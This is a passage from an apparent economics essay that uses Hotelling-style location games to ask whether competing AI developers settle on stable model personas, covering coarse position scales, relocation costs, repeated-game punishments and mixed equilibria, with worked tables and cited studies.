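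Survey averages can also miss a minority of users who always choose the closest model. Suppose that 10% of users do this, while the other 90% don't care about persona and are split equally among three developers. The indifferent users give no developer a reason to stay in the middle, so the 10% determine where all three want to position their models, even though a survey would find that persona hardly matters on average. The gains from moving are only a tenth as large as in the original game. Grok's users, who rated content policy above everything else, may be a minority of this kind.

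## How many positions a developer can take

Strict users, even if they are a minority, give developers a reason to move only if a profitable position is available. When three models are at 0.5, a developer does best by moving to somewhere like 0.51. If personas came in only a few distinct kinds, there might be nothing at 0.51, and the nearest alternative might be so far away that moving there would lose users. Three developers could then settle even if every user picked the closest model.

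### Five positions or six

Suppose that the available positions are equally spaced, with one at each end of the axis, and that users are spread evenly. Developers at the same position split its users equally. Whether three developers have a pure equilibrium then depends on how many positions there are:

| Positions | Where three developers settle | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two at one end, one at the other | 25%, 25%, 50% |
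| 3 | All at 1/2 | 33.3% each |
| 4 | Two at 1/3, one at 2/3 (or the mirror image) | 25%, 25%, 50% |
| 5 | 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 | 37.5%, 25%, 37.5% |
| 6 or more | Nowhere | |

With three positions, a developer that leaves the centre has to go all the way to an end, where it gets only 25%. With five positions, these are all the possible moves:

| Who moves | New position | Share before | Share after |
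|---|---|---|---|
| The developer at 1/4 | 0 | 37.5% | 25% |
| | 1/2 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| | 3/4 | 37.5% | 18.8% |
| | 1 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| The developer at 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| | 1/4 or 3/4 | 25% | 25% |

The developer at 3/4 faces the same options as the one at 1/4, in mirror image. No developer can gain by moving, but the one in the middle loses nothing by joining a neighbour. If it joins the one at 1/4, the developer at 3/4 can move to 1/2 and get 62.5%. One of the two at 1/4 then does best by moving to 3/4. Users now have the same three personas to choose from as before, though two of the developers have changed theirs.

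With six or more positions, the gap between neighbouring positions, *h*, is at most 1/5. Every arrangement then gives somebody a reason to move:

- **The developers are at three different positions.** Each outer developer must be right next to the middle one, or it could gain by moving a step closer. That leaves the middle developer with a share of *h*. If it jumps over a neighbour, towards the end of the axis that is farther away, it gets at least ½ − 1.5*h*. This is more than *h* if *h* is below 1/5. If *h* is exactly 1/5, there is no position at 0.5, so the farther end is at least 0.6 away and the jump raises the developer's share from 20% to at least 30%.
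- **Two share a position and the third is to their right.** The third must again be one step away. If the pair is two or more steps from the left end, one of them gains by stepping left. Otherwise each has at most 0.75*h*, or 15%, and one of them can get at least 50% by jumping over the third.
- **All three share a position.** Each has a third of the users, and one of them can get at least 40% by stepping towards the farther end.

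Just above the cutoff, the incentive to move is small. With six positions, if two developers are at 0.4 and one is at 0.6, nobody can gain more than five percentage points. On finer scales, the same reasoning as for the continuous line shows that somebody can always gain at least 0.1 − *h*/2. That is 7.5 points with 21 positions and 9.5 with 101, so a scale with a hundred positions is hardly different from a continuous one. (Huang (2011), in *The mixed strategy equilibrium of the three-firm location game*, finds a mixed equilibrium for three firms on a scale with finitely many positions, and its probabilities have several peaks.)

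The cutoff of five positions also depends on users being spread evenly. Three developers can share a point on a continuous line only if many users favour exactly that point, but on a coarse scale it is enough for many users to be near it. All three developers can settle at a position if no more than a third of users are more than half a step to its left and no more than a third are more than half a step to its right.

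With five positions and symmetric tastes, the outcome depends on the share of users whose favourite points lie in the middle quarter of the axis. If that share is between a quarter and a third, the developers settle at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If it is more than a third, they all settle at the centre. An even spread puts exactly a quarter of users there, so the middle developer is indifferent between staying and moving. A slight slope in the user distribution would make it move, unless a few more users preferred something moderate.

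If users' tastes follow a bell curve and one position is at its centre, three developers can settle when neighbouring positions are at least about 0.64 standard deviations apart. At that spacing, about seven positions fit in the range that contains 95% of users, so a persona scale could have a few more than five positions, but not dozens, and still let three developers settle.

### Rows, rings and grids

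In *Multi-Player Diffusion Games on Graph Classes*, Bulteau, Froese and Talmon (2014) found that three is also the exception in a game with different rules. Each company picks one person in a social network, and its product spreads to that person's neighbours, then to theirs. Anyone two companies reach at the same moment buys from neither, and companies that pick the same person get nobody. If the network is a row of people, three companies have a pure equilibrium only if the row has five people or fewer. With any other number of companies, a row of any length has one.

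In their proof, the outer companies in a row of six or more positions gain by moving next to the middle one, which leaves it with a single customer. The middle company can then get at least two by jumping to the outside. *Computational Complexity of Competitive Diffusion on (Un)weighted Graphs* (2014) gives essentially the same proof, though developers who choose the same persona split the users in one game and get nothing in the other. This suggests that the cutoff doesn't depend much on that rule.

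Adding a second coarse axis doesn't help three developers settle. Bulteau and colleagues prove that three companies have no pure equilibrium on a rectangular grid with at least five rows and five columns. If warmth and caution each had five levels, three developers choosing among the 25 possible personas still couldn't settle under these rules.

Some other shapes guarantee an equilibrium. Three companies always have one on a ring of any size. Four companies always have one if personas are lists of yes-or-no traits and the distance between two personas is the number of traits on which they differ. But *The Existence of Equilibria in the 3-Facility Hotelling Model in a Tree* finds that three sellers on a tree with customers only at its nodes may have an equilibrium where they cluster, one where they stand apart, or none.

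A ring represents most persona axes poorly, because it would put the most permissive model next to the most cautious one. The yes-or-no list is more realistic, but the result assumes that every combination of traits is equally popular.

### When there are enough developers

If the number of positions is fixed, a pure equilibrium exists once there are enough developers. *Competing over a finite number of locations* (Núñez and Scarsini, 2015) proves this without assuming that the positions lie on a line or form any other shape. Each user ranks the positions and picks the highest-ranked one that some developer occupies. In this equilibrium, the number of developers at each position is roughly proportional to the number of users who rank it first.

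As in the Heterogeneous Data Game, this result depends on developers sharing positions. A developer that leaves a shared position loses its users there, whereas one that was alone can keep many of its users when it moves to a neighbouring position. If every position is shared, a developer considering a move only has to compare the number of users at each position with the number of rivals it would share them with. If developers join one at a time and each picks the position where it would get the most users, none of them later wants to switch.

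*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* shows that the rule given earlier for Hotelling's line also applies here. Developers can settle if their number is at least 2 divided by the share of users who rank the least popular position first, which allows for at least two developers at every position. With five equally spaced positions and evenly spread users, each end is the first choice of 12.5% of users, so 16 developers are enough. Two locate at each end and four at each position in between, and each developer gets 6.25% of users.

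By this rule, *m* equally spaced positions need 4(*m* − 1) developers. The nine developers counted earlier would be enough for three positions, which need eight, but not for four, which need 12. If only 2% of users prefer the most permissive model available, the rule requires 100 developers.

Smaller numbers can be enough, as the case of three developers and five positions shows. But the general rule can't be relaxed, because *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* constructs markets with no pure equilibrium just below the threshold. A small market from the same family shows how this happens. Seven developers choose among three personas, X, Y and Z. X is the first choice of 14.3% of users, Y of 21.4% and Z of 64.3%, and users who like X best would take Y next. The rule asks for 14 developers. With seven, they can go round like this:

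| At X | At Y | At Z | Next move | Mover's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | X to Y | 14.3% → 17.9% |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | Z to X | 12.9% → 14.3% |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Y to Z | 10.7% → 12.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | (as at the start) | |

The developer at X gains by moving to Y because its users follow it there. A developer from the crowded Z then moves to the empty X. Each move is the mover's best reply, and no other arrangement of the seven is an equilibrium either.

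This example also reveals a mistake in Núñez and Scarsini's paper. Their formula for how many sellers are enough gives six here. By their test, the first row of the table is an equilibrium, but the test leaves out the possibility that a seller alone at a position keeps its customers when it moves. The mistake doesn't affect their main theorem, which is only that some number of sellers is large enough.

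With many developers, the theorems predict that developers will spread out in proportion to users' first choices instead of crowding around the middle. *Large Spatial Competition* (Nuñez and Scarsini, 2017) finds the same pattern in mixed equilibria, even when some sellers are better than others at attracting customers. But these results apply to markets where every persona has several suppliers. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* leaves smaller markets as an open problem, and the AI market is one of these unless users recognise only two or three personas.

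### Choosing from a fixed pool of models

Wei and colleagues study a market where platforms have few positions to choose from because they don't build their own models. A platform such as the design tool Canva chooses among the models that providers offer, and users go to the platform whose model scores highest for their type. A platform's payoff is the share of users it wins multiplied by how well its model scores with them.

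Their proof that a pure equilibrium can be missing needs only two platforms, three models and three equally common types of user:

| User type | Score of model 1 | Score of model 2 | Score of model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

If both platforms use model 1, each gets 0.05. One of them can get 0.1 by switching to model 3, which B and C prefer to model 1. The other is left with 0.067 and does best by switching to model 2, which A and B prefer to model 3. Model 1 in turn beats model 2, so the cycle repeats, and at each step the losing platform can do better by switching. Núñez and Scarsini use nearly the same example to show that a market with two sellers and three locations may have no equilibrium.

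These tastes can't come from a single persona axis. If three models are on a line, the middle one is never anyone's last choice, but here every model is the last choice of one type. So the example isn't a smaller version of the three-seller problem. Like the earlier market with three user types at the corners of a triangle, it has no median where two developers could settle, even though they have only a few positions to choose from.

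Wei and colleagues also give an example in which adding a third platform keeps the platforms from settling. With six models and six types of user, two platforms settle on models 3 and 6. Three platforms cycle through best responses, and the models on offer are first 1 and 3, then 3 and 6, then 1, 3 and 6. The paper reports that users are slightly worse off in this cycle than with two platforms. That can't be right, because the welfare measure counts the best model available to each user, so adding model 1 to models 3 and 6 can't lower it.

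Random choice by users doesn't necessarily stop such cycles. If there are finitely many arrangements and none is an equilibrium, then in every arrangement some platform can gain at least a fixed amount Δ > 0 by switching. At a low enough temperature, random choice changes every payoff by less than Δ/4, so that platform still gains at least Δ/2. Wei and colleagues also work out a case with two platforms at a temperature of 0.1, where users choose a model that scores 0.1 higher about 2.7 times as often. The best reply to model 1 is model 3, the best reply to 3 is 2, and the best reply to 2 is 1.

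These examples show that cycles can happen, and the simulations give some idea of how often. In the main simulation, Wei and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of ten kinds of thing, then made five versions that favoured different subjects, such as ships and trucks or cats and dogs. Three platforms took turns choosing a version as the number of available versions grew from one to five. Adding a distinctive version made the platforms more varied, while adding a strong version that resembled an existing favourite made them more alike. One run plotted in the paper ends in a best-response cycle and another in an equilibrium.

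Most of the other reported results are equilibria. With all five versions available, three platforms settled under each of six mixes of users. They all chose the same version in three cases, split two to one in two, and each chose a different version in one. Three platforms also settled in all three tests with a pool of four language models, and the simulations with artificial data always reached an equilibrium.

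This gives some support to the view that developers settle, but the models in these tests differed in quality as well as in kind. In the language test, one model had the best score on four of the five benchmarks, and with one mix of users all three platforms chose it. Platforms that agree on which model is best have little reason to keep switching in response to each other. Personas of equally capable models would be a harder test, because the differences between them are mostly a matter of taste.

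The pool also grows whenever someone trains a new model. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a new version to win users from the existing ones, and it displaced the best of them. A platform that licenses models may have to choose from a short list, but OpenAI or Anthropic can train a new model whenever the existing ones leave a profitable gap.

### How coarse real personas are

A developer that trains its own model can probably adjust the persona's position in small steps. Two versions in the image experiment favoured the same subjects, cats and dogs, and differed only in how strongly the training pushed them that way. A developer could similarly train a little more or a little less on warm or cautious answers, and the method doesn't limit it to five settings. ChatGPT's trait controls have only three settings each, but they adjust a default that OpenAI can set anywhere.

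Training isn't perfectly precise, though. Wei and colleagues tested two methods for making a competitive model, and the one that changes the mix of training data gave variable results. This imprecision has a different effect from a coarse scale. It makes it hard to place a model between two close rivals, but it hardly reduces the gain from leaving a crowded spot. Suppose two rivals are at 0.5 and a developer aims for 0.51 but may land anywhere from 0.46 to 0.56. It gets between 47% and 50% of the market wherever it lands, unless it hits 0.5 exactly.

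Even if each developer had only a few workable personas, those personas might differ between developers. In *Voronoi Choice Games*, each player chooses from its own short list of locations. The paper proves that a pure equilibrium always exists on a circle if all the listed locations are different, but a line can behave differently because it has ends.

Slight differences between developers' moderate personas can push one developer to an extreme, even though all of them still settle. Suppose three developers can each choose either end of an axis from 0 to 1 or a moderate persona, and their moderate personas are at 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51, a difference users might not even notice. If all three choose the moderate persona, the developer at 0.5 gets 1% of users. It would get 24.5% at either end. If it moves to 0, the other two get 25.5% and 50%, and nobody can gain by moving. With identical moderate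 personas, the developers would also settle, but all three would stay in the middle with a third of the users each.

That example still assumes that users respond to a difference of 0.01. Suppose instead that developers can place models anywhere, but users ignore differences in distance below some threshold and choose at random among models that seem equally close. Three developers at 0.5 then stay there if at least half of users have favourite points within that threshold of the centre. If users are spread evenly, the threshold has to be at least a quarter of the axis. Users would have to ignore the difference between a model at 0.5 and one at 0.7. That seems implausible for caution, where one model answers a question and another refuses, but it's easier to believe for something like slight differences in warmth.

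Researchers could find the real threshold by showing people answers from two models that differ by a known amount on one trait and measuring how large the difference must be before people reliably prefer the model closer to their taste. The backlash against small changes in ChatGPT's tone suggests that some users notice fine differences. But those users were comparing the changed model with a version they had talked to every day, which is easier than comparing two companies' models before choosing between them.

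## What a change of position costs and how fast rivals answer

Even if users notice fine differences and a better position is unoccupied, a developer that moves there must change its model, test it and risk annoying its existing users, and its rivals may respond soon afterwards. In the three-seller theorem, a move is worthwhile if it wins any extra share. If the gain must also justify the effort and risk of moving, three developers may have good reason to stay where they are.

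### How much a move must cost

An *approximate equilibrium* is a set of positions from which no developer can gain more than a stated amount by moving. For three developers and evenly spread users, the smallest amount for which one exists is the tenth of the market calculated earlier, with the developers at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

Arrangements with shared points do worse. If all three developers share a point, one of them can gain at least a sixth of the market. If two share a point *p* and the third is at *q*, to their right, let *g* be the most that anyone can gain:

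- The third developer gains (*q* − *p*)/2 by moving right beside the pair, so *q* − *p* is at most 2*g*.
- One of the pair has (*p* + *q*)/4 and can get *p* by stepping left. For that to gain no more than *g*, *p* can be at most 3*g*, which means that *q* is at most 5*g*.
- It can also get 1 − *q* by jumping over the third developer. That gains at least 1 − 7*g*, so *g* is at least 1/8.

A pair at 3/8 and a single developer at 5/8 reach that limit exactly.

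So three developers can have no reason to move if a move costs as much as a tenth of the market would bring in before rivals respond. Higher costs make other arrangements stable too, including some that suit users better. Users are closest to a model on average when the developers are at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. But an outer developer there can raise its share from 33.3% to almost 50% by moving next to the middle one, so a move must cost as much as a sixth of the market would bring in before rivals respond to keep the outer developers in place.

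An uneven spread of users can lower the required cost, though not by much. Fournier proves that with three sellers, somebody can always gain at least 1/14 of the market, however users are spread along the line. A slightly different count raises this to 1/12. If the developers are apart and nobody can gain more than *g*, the middle one has at most 2*g*, because each neighbour could take the half of its territory that faces them. The middle developer could instead stand just outside or just inside either neighbour. Those four territories cover the whole market between them, so one of them contains at least a quarter of the users. The gain from moving there is at least ¼ − 2*g*, which makes *g* at least 1/12. (With shared points it is at least 1/10.)

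### Stopping a chase that has started

A cost of a tenth is enough to stop developers moving only if they are already in the right places. In *Stability of Nash equilibria in locational games*, Bhadury and Eiselt (1995) study pairs of sellers and ask how large a tax on moving would make them stop. They note that the answer can depend on where the sellers start and how they break ties. For games that have an equilibrium, they ask instead how large a subsidy would make a seller leave it. By that measure, even two developers at 0.5 are only weakly settled, since half a percent of the market would compensate one of them for moving to 0.51.

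With three developers, a chase stops only if changing position costs at least a sixth of the market. Each move in the chase leaves the mover beside a rival. Suppose two developers are side by side and the third is a distance *d* away. The third gains *d*/2 by moving in beside them. The developer in the middle has *d*/2, and the two outer stretches add up to 1 − *d*, so it gains at least ½ − *d* by jumping to the longer one. To stop both moves, the cost must be at least as large as each gain. At *d* = 1/3 both gains can be as small as a sixth, and at any other distance one of them is larger.

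If the cost is 18% and the developers start at 0.48, 0.49 and 0.50, only the middle one wants to move. It jumps to the outside, which leaves another developer in the middle, and the group widens slightly with each jump. With steps of 0.01, as before, they stop at 0.34, 0.65 and 0.66 (or the mirror image), with 49.5%, 16% and 34.5% of the users. If the cost is only 10%, they never stop moving.

It also matters whether the cost depends on how far a developer moves. Eiselt compares a fixed cost per move with one proportional to distance, for two sellers with unequal pull. The more alike the sellers are, the higher the proportional cost must be to stop them from moving. If one has twice the other's pull, moving the whole length of the street must cost 1⅓ times what all customers spend in a round. If it has only 10% more, the cost must be about 10.5 times that spending, because well-matched sellers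 can win many customers with a short move. Three bunched developers can do the same. In the earlier table, A once gained 48.5 percentage points by moving 0.02. A cost that depends only on distance would hardly discourage such a move, while a fixed cost for retraining and testing applies to small moves as well as large ones.

### Gains measured against a developer's own size

In *From Hotelling to Load Balancing*, Feldotto, Lenzner and colleagues (2019) measure a seller's gain from moving as a percentage of its current share. When three sellers are at about 0.28, 0.5 and 0.72, none can gain more than 28% by moving. The paper proves that no arrangement has a lower maximum gain.

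This measure suits costs that grow with the size of the developer, such as users leaving because they dislike the change. Three developers can stay at those positions if any move would drive away 22% of the users the mover would otherwise have, since 1.28 × 0.78 is about 1. That would be a very large backlash, especially since many of the users a developer hopes to win have never used its old persona and have no reason to resent the new one.

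Feldotto and colleagues object that exact equilibria assume actors will change course completely for a tiny gain. This is a good objection in larger markets. They show that when four to ten sellers stand mostly in pairs, no seller can raise its share by more than about 8.7% by moving, even when customers also avoid crowded sellers. For a developer with a quarter of the market, that is about two percentage points. The objection is weaker for three developers, because a company that could grow by 28% would probably notice.

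### Whether a move pays for itself

A developer that wins users by moving keeps its gain only until rivals respond. As a rough test, a move pays only if

share gained × yearly value of the market × years until rivals answer > cost of the move

The yearly value should be the revenue from users minus the cost of serving them, so free users may count for little. The two cases below use invented numbers. In both, the market is worth $10 billion a year and the move wins ten percentage points of market share.

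| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Trains the model again | Edits its instructions |
| Cost, including tests and lost users | $300 million | $30 million |
| Rivals answer after | 9 months | 1 week |
| Reward if users switch at once | $750 million | $19 million |
| Reward if the ten points build up evenly over a year | $281 million | $0.2 million |

If users switch at once, the slow move is profitable and the fast one isn't. Ten points are worth $1 billion a year. The slow move costs $300 million and gives nine months of advantage, which works out to $400 million a year, while the fast one costs $30 million and gives a week, which works out to about $1.6 billion a year. Making personas easier to change lowers the cost of a move, which encourages developers to try one, but it also lets rivals answer sooner, which shortens the advantage. If cost and reply time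 both fall to a tenth, the test gives the same result.

In the last row, users take time to switch. The reward then grows with the square of the reply time, because a longer wait gives the developer both more users and more time to earn from them. Under this assumption, even the slow move is no longer profitable.

The test also overstates the benefit of moving, since it assumes that a developer only falls back to its old share when rivals respond. In the earlier table, A's first move raises its share from 35% to 49.5%, but after its rivals respond, its share averages only 22% until its next turn. A would therefore have lost by moving even if moving were free.

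### Expected replies

In a one-shot game, rivals cannot respond to a developer's choice of position. Osborne and Pitchik recommend a repeated game for firms that can relocate. In that game, developers choose positions in each round after seeing what the others did before. Each can follow a plan such as "stay here unless somebody moves", and these plans can be in equilibrium even if the positions are not an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

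The usual threat in such games is a price war that hurts everyone. That isn't available here, because shares always add up to 100% and one developer's loss is another's gain. But two developers can gang up on the third. If they stand at 1/4 and 3/4, the third can't get more than 25% anywhere. Suppose that the three developers follow these rules:

1. They start at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, with a third of the users each.
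2. If one of them moves, the other two go to 1/4 and 3/4 in the next round and stay there. The one that moved goes to 1/2 and gets 25%.
3. If one of the two punishers leaves its place, it becomes the one that the others punish.

An outer developer that breaks the first rule gains almost 17 percentage points for one round and then loses about 8 in every later round. This is worthwhile only if it values each round less than two-thirds as much as the one before. The punishers are better off than before, with 37.5% each. Either could get 50% for a round by moving next to the middle developer, but would then drop to 25% itself, so the move is worthwhile only if it values each round less than half as much as the one before. The punished developer can't improve on 25%. So if all three are patient enough, none gains by breaking the rules, and three developers can stay still forever even though moving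 is free.

Companies don't need much patience to stay put if rivals respond quickly. A company that discounts future income by 10% a year would be tempted to move only if its rivals took more than four years to respond. At 30%, the rivals would have to take more than a year and a half.

The positions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 are the easiest to hold with a relocation cost, but the threat of rivals' replies can't keep developers there. The middle developer has only a 20% share in that arrangement, and it can always get at least 25% if it knows where its rivals will stand.

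The rules are also hard for the companies to follow. The two punishers have to agree, without talking, on which of them goes to 1/4 and which to 3/4, and they have to tell a deliberate move from a training run that landed slightly off target. Patient developers could also keep many other arrangements in place in the same way, so the repeated game shows that they can settle but doesn't predict where.

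### Staying put on purpose

A developer may even benefit from being unable to move. In *Inflexible Repositioning*, Cong and Zhou (2019) model two firms that compete on price and position while users' tastes may become more or less alike. Before knowing which will happen, each firm chooses whether to be flexible (able to move freely later) or rigid (unable to move).

If the rival is rigid, flexibility is always the better choice. If the rival is flexible, rigidity can pay. When tastes spread out, two flexible firms would both move outwards. A rigid firm stays nearer the centre, which pushes its rival even farther out. When tastes draw together, the rigid firm is stuck too far from the centre. The formulas give these profits, in units where each firm earns 3 if tastes don't change, and with the number of users held fixed:

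| Users' tastes | Each firm, if both are flexible | Rigid firm | Its flexible rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread doubles | 12 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| Spread halves | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Average, if equally likely | 6.4 | 7.0 | 4.4 |

Cong and Zhou emphasise that rigidity can benefit both firms, because a rigid firm stuck far from the centre competes less fiercely on price. In this example, the rigid firm gains whenever the chance of the spread doubling is above about 16%, but both firms gain only when that chance is between about 16% and 17%.

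This model has two firms and includes prices, so it doesn't solve the three-developer problem, but it suggests that developers partly choose how hard it is to change position. A developer that publishes a detailed account of its AI model's values, as Anthropic does, makes it more embarrassing to change them later. The company may do this out of conviction, but it could affect rivals the same way a strategic commitment would.

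Tastes can also drift in one direction. Villas-Boas (2018), in *A Dynamic Model of Repositioning*, studies a single firm and finds that, because each move requires a fixed investment, the firm stays put for long periods and occasionally jumps. Ning and Villas-Boas (2022) add a competitor. As tastes move away from both firms, one follows first, and the other moves only if the drift continues. A persona that stays the same for a year could mean that its developer is satisfied with it, or that the gap between the persona and users' tastes isn't yet large enough to justify a change.

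### What radio stations paid

AI developers don't seem to publish what a persona change costs them. Radio offers a comparison, because a station's format (country, rock, news and so on) is a position that it picks to attract listeners. Sweeting (2013), in *Dynamic Product Positioning in Differentiated Product Markets*, estimated the cost of changing format from the choices of 2,375 American stations between 2002 and 2005:

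| Population of the local market | Cost of a switch | Average yearly revenue of a station |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1 million | $2.5 million | $4.8 million |
| 250,000 to 1 million | $0.67 million | $1.4 million |
| Under 250,000 | $0.23 million | $0.6 million |

A switch cost roughly 40% to 50% of a year's revenue. Radio companies kept only 20% to 40% of revenue as operating income, so a switch in the largest markets cost between 1.3 and 2.6 years of that income. These estimates are uncertain. Sweeting's other methods put the cost in the largest markets at between $1.5 million and $18.7 million, though Sweeting considers the highest figure implausible.

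One radio station in North Carolina switched from country music to sports in 2007. It spent nine months planning the change and replaced all its presenters and advertising sales staff. Before the switch, it played rock for a couple of months to drive away country fans who would have complained about the sports. The owners expected the move to take at least two years to pay for itself.

If changing a persona were as expensive, three developers could probably settle. Suppose they have equal revenues and a change costs each of them half a year's revenue, which is a sixth of the whole market's annual revenue. That is just enough to stop a chase if rivals take a year to answer, and more than enough if they answer sooner.

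### What a persona change involves

Changing a persona is probably much cheaper than changing a radio format, at least in direct costs. The quickest way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This needs no training, and the developer can undo it just as quickly. It suits changes of tone, such as shorter answers or fewer compliments, but may be less reliable for changing values that training has built in more deeply.

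Further training can change more. The developer needs computing time and examples of the behaviour it wants. It also has to test the model again, because making a model warmer might also make it more likely to agree with a user who is wrong. Training a new model costs far more, but developers do that anyway to make their models more capable, so giving the new model a different persona adds little to the cost. A change of persona therefore costs less when it comes with a new release, which is also when users expect something to change.

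Suppose a persona change costs a developer 1% of its yearly revenue. With three equal developers, that is a third of a percent of the market's yearly revenue. A change that immediately won ten percentage points of market share would recover this cost in about 12 days, so the cost would deter developers from moving only if rivals responded sooner. A rival could edit a system prompt in that time, but it would first have to notice the change and decide it mattered.

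Existing users may be a bigger obstacle to changing a persona than the work involved, as the complaints about ChatGPT's tone suggest. But users who complain don't always leave, and a developer can reduce the disruption by keeping the old persona as an option. The risk of losing users also depends on the direction of the change, since those who already wanted a blunter model won't leave because it has become blunter.

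A business that builds products on a model may have written its own instructions around the way the model usually replies, and its software may expect answers in a certain form. If the model starts refusing requests it used to accept, or adds friendly remarks to what should be a bare list, the product can break, and the business has to test everything again. Developers can avoid much of this by letting businesses stay on an older version for a time. That makes it easier to change the persona in the chat app, where developers compete for users who care about manner, but developers then have to run and maintain several versions at once.

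## What happens when there is no pure equilibrium

If developers can cheaply change the persona in their chat apps, relocation costs won't always hold three of them in place. The never-settle view assumes that they will then chase one another. Game theorists usually look for a mixed equilibrium instead, in which each seller picks its position at random so that rivals can't easily predict it. Economists have also simulated sellers who react to their rivals' last moves, and have paid people to play the game in a laboratory. The results differ on how much the sellers move.

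### Positions that rivals can't predict

In 1982, Avner Shaked, who proved the result about three firms on a disc, found a mixed equilibrium for three sellers on a line. Each seller picks its position uniformly at random between 1/4 and 3/4 of the way along the line.

We can check this by placing developer A in the middle half, at a distance *a* from 1/4 and *b* from 3/4, so that *a* + *b* = ½. Each rival is to A's left with probability 2*a* and to its right with probability 2*b*.

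- With probability 4*b*², both rivals are on the right. The nearer one is *b*/3 away on average, so A's average share is ¼ + *a* + *b*/6.
- With probability 4*a*², both are on the left, and A averages ¼ + *b* + *a*/6.
- With probability 8*ab*, there is one on each side. A gets half the gap between them, which averages 1/8.

Weighting the three shares by their probabilities and adding them gives A an expected share of *a*² + *ab* + *b*² + 4*ab*(*a* + *b*) + ⅔(*a*³ + *b*³). This equals 1/3 whenever *a* + *b* = ½, so A does equally well anywhere in the middle half. Outside it, A's expected share falls by half a percentage point for every 0.01 A moves farther out.

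Some positions are riskier than others, though. At 1/2, A's share averages 54% if both rivals are on the same side of A and 12.5% if they are on opposite sides, and the two cases are equally likely. At 1/4, A's share is always between 25% and 50%.

Osborne and Pitchik found a second equilibrium, in which one developer always stays at 1/2 and the other two draw their positions at random from between 5/24 and 19/24 (about 0.21 and 0.79). Those two mostly choose points near the ends of that range. By the paper's formula, a point at either end is 16 times as likely as one next to the centre, and each of the two is outside the stretch from 0.3 to 0.7 about 64% of the time. The developer at 1/2 does best, averaging 38/96 of the users (39.6%), while the other two average 29/96 each (30.2%).

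That is a good reason to settle at the centre only if the other two developers choose without knowing which side of the centre the other will take. Suppose B and C know that A is stuck at 0.5 and can see each other's positions. They can stand at 0.49 and 0.51, take 49.5% of the users each, and leave A with 1%. Neither has a reason to jump to the other side, because that would reduce its share to 48.5%. Being predictable is safer at the edge of the group, as with the patient developer at 0.8 in the earlier example.

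### Random without dice

A company that picked its model's persona by lottery would look odd, and Osborne and Pitchik concede that the idea of deliberate randomising may not appeal to everyone. They offer another interpretation, in which each firm learns about customers from its own market surveys, which contain errors. Each firm picks a definite position based on its survey, but the choice looks random to rivals who haven't seen that survey.

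For an AI developer, the survey might be a private test of which answers its users prefer. One developer's test might overestimate how blunt users want a model to be, and another's might overestimate how warm they want it to be. Each developer would choose a persona with complete confidence, but an outsider couldn't predict either choice.

The mathematical results behind this interpretation don't quite cover the location game. Some assume that each player has finitely many options. Others assume that payoffs never jump, but a seller that moves from one side of a rival to the other can gain or lose a large share at once. Osborne and Pitchik think the most relevant result is by the game theorist John Harsanyi, who showed for a different class of games that slight private uncertainty can produce almost the same spread of choices as deliberate randomising, and they suggest the same may be true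 here. The interpretation also requires each player's private information to be independent of the others'. If all three developers relied on the same public ratings of chatbots, each could make a good guess at what the others had concluded.

On either interpretation, no firm has to keep moving. In Osborne and Pitchik's one-shot game, the firms choose their positions once and keep them, even though at least one will regret its choice.

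Developers might instead choose again with every new generation of models, without seeing what the others are about to release. If each draws a new position at random, as in Shaked's equilibrium, its persona shifts by an average of a sixth of the axis between generations, even though the distribution it draws from stays the same. This fits developers that train new models in parallel and in secret, but not one that looks at its rivals' released models and then edits a system prompt.

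Mixed equilibria also exist for larger numbers of developers, but they are hard to calculate. Osborne and Pitchik could find an explicit formula only for three firms with evenly spread customers. They also proved, under some conditions, that the distribution from which each firm draws its position approaches the distribution of customers as the number of firms grows. The same pattern appears in large markets with a fixed number of positions.

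### Sellers who react to what they last saw

To play a mixed equilibrium, each company has to work out the right probability of choosing each position and trust that its rivals have done the same. It's easier to look at where the rivals are and move to the best available position. If every company does that, the result is very different from a mixed equilibrium.

Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend (2017), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Revisited*, simulated this behaviour with three to eight players on a line of 3,001 to 300,001 equally spaced positions. In each round, all players moved at once, and each made its best reply to the positions in the previous round, except that one choice in a thousand was random. The simulations ran for 110 million rounds, and the results exclude the first 10 million.

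Three players hardly ever left the centre. For 99% of the time, their average distance from it was no more than the next table shows.

| Players | With 3,001 positions | With 300,001 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 steps (0.07% of the line) | 2 steps (0.0007%) |
| 4 | 15 steps (0.5%) | 15 steps (0.005%) |
| 6 | 140 steps (4.7%) | 154 steps (0.05%) |
| 8 | 409 steps (13.6%) | 526 steps (0.2%) |

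Individual players still move all the time. In one pattern that three players can fall into, one sits at the exact centre and the other two sit together one step to its left. Each of those two would do better alone on the right, so both move there. They are then crowded together again, so they move back, and the cycle repeats for ever. The player at the centre never moves and always has half the market.

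The hops can also be much wider. The conditions that Hanaki and colleagues give imply that three players who never make mistakes can jump back and forth across almost half the line forever, because they all reply at once to positions that the others are about to leave. Rare mistakes break up these wide swings. A single random move by the player who is alone on its side of the centre can put all three on the same side. They then work their way inwards until they are bunched in the middle. It takes at least two mistakes to dislodge them for long, so they spend almost all their time there in the long run.

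In the simulations, positions never stop changing, but the changes are far too small for a user to notice. For users, the result is practically the same as having three models fixed at 0.5. That isn't good for them, since the average user is then 0.25 from the nearest model. If developers drew positions as in Shaked's equilibrium, the average distance would be about 0.16, and the best possible arrangement would reduce it to 0.08.

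Several changes to the rules left this result largely unchanged. When Hanaki and colleagues had players move only if another position was strictly better, the distances for three players didn't change. When one randomly chosen player moved at a time, three players on the 3,001-position line were within five steps of the centre 99% of the time. The wide swings between 0.25 and 0.75 in the earlier example therefore seem to depend on its rule that the developer with the smallest share always moves next.

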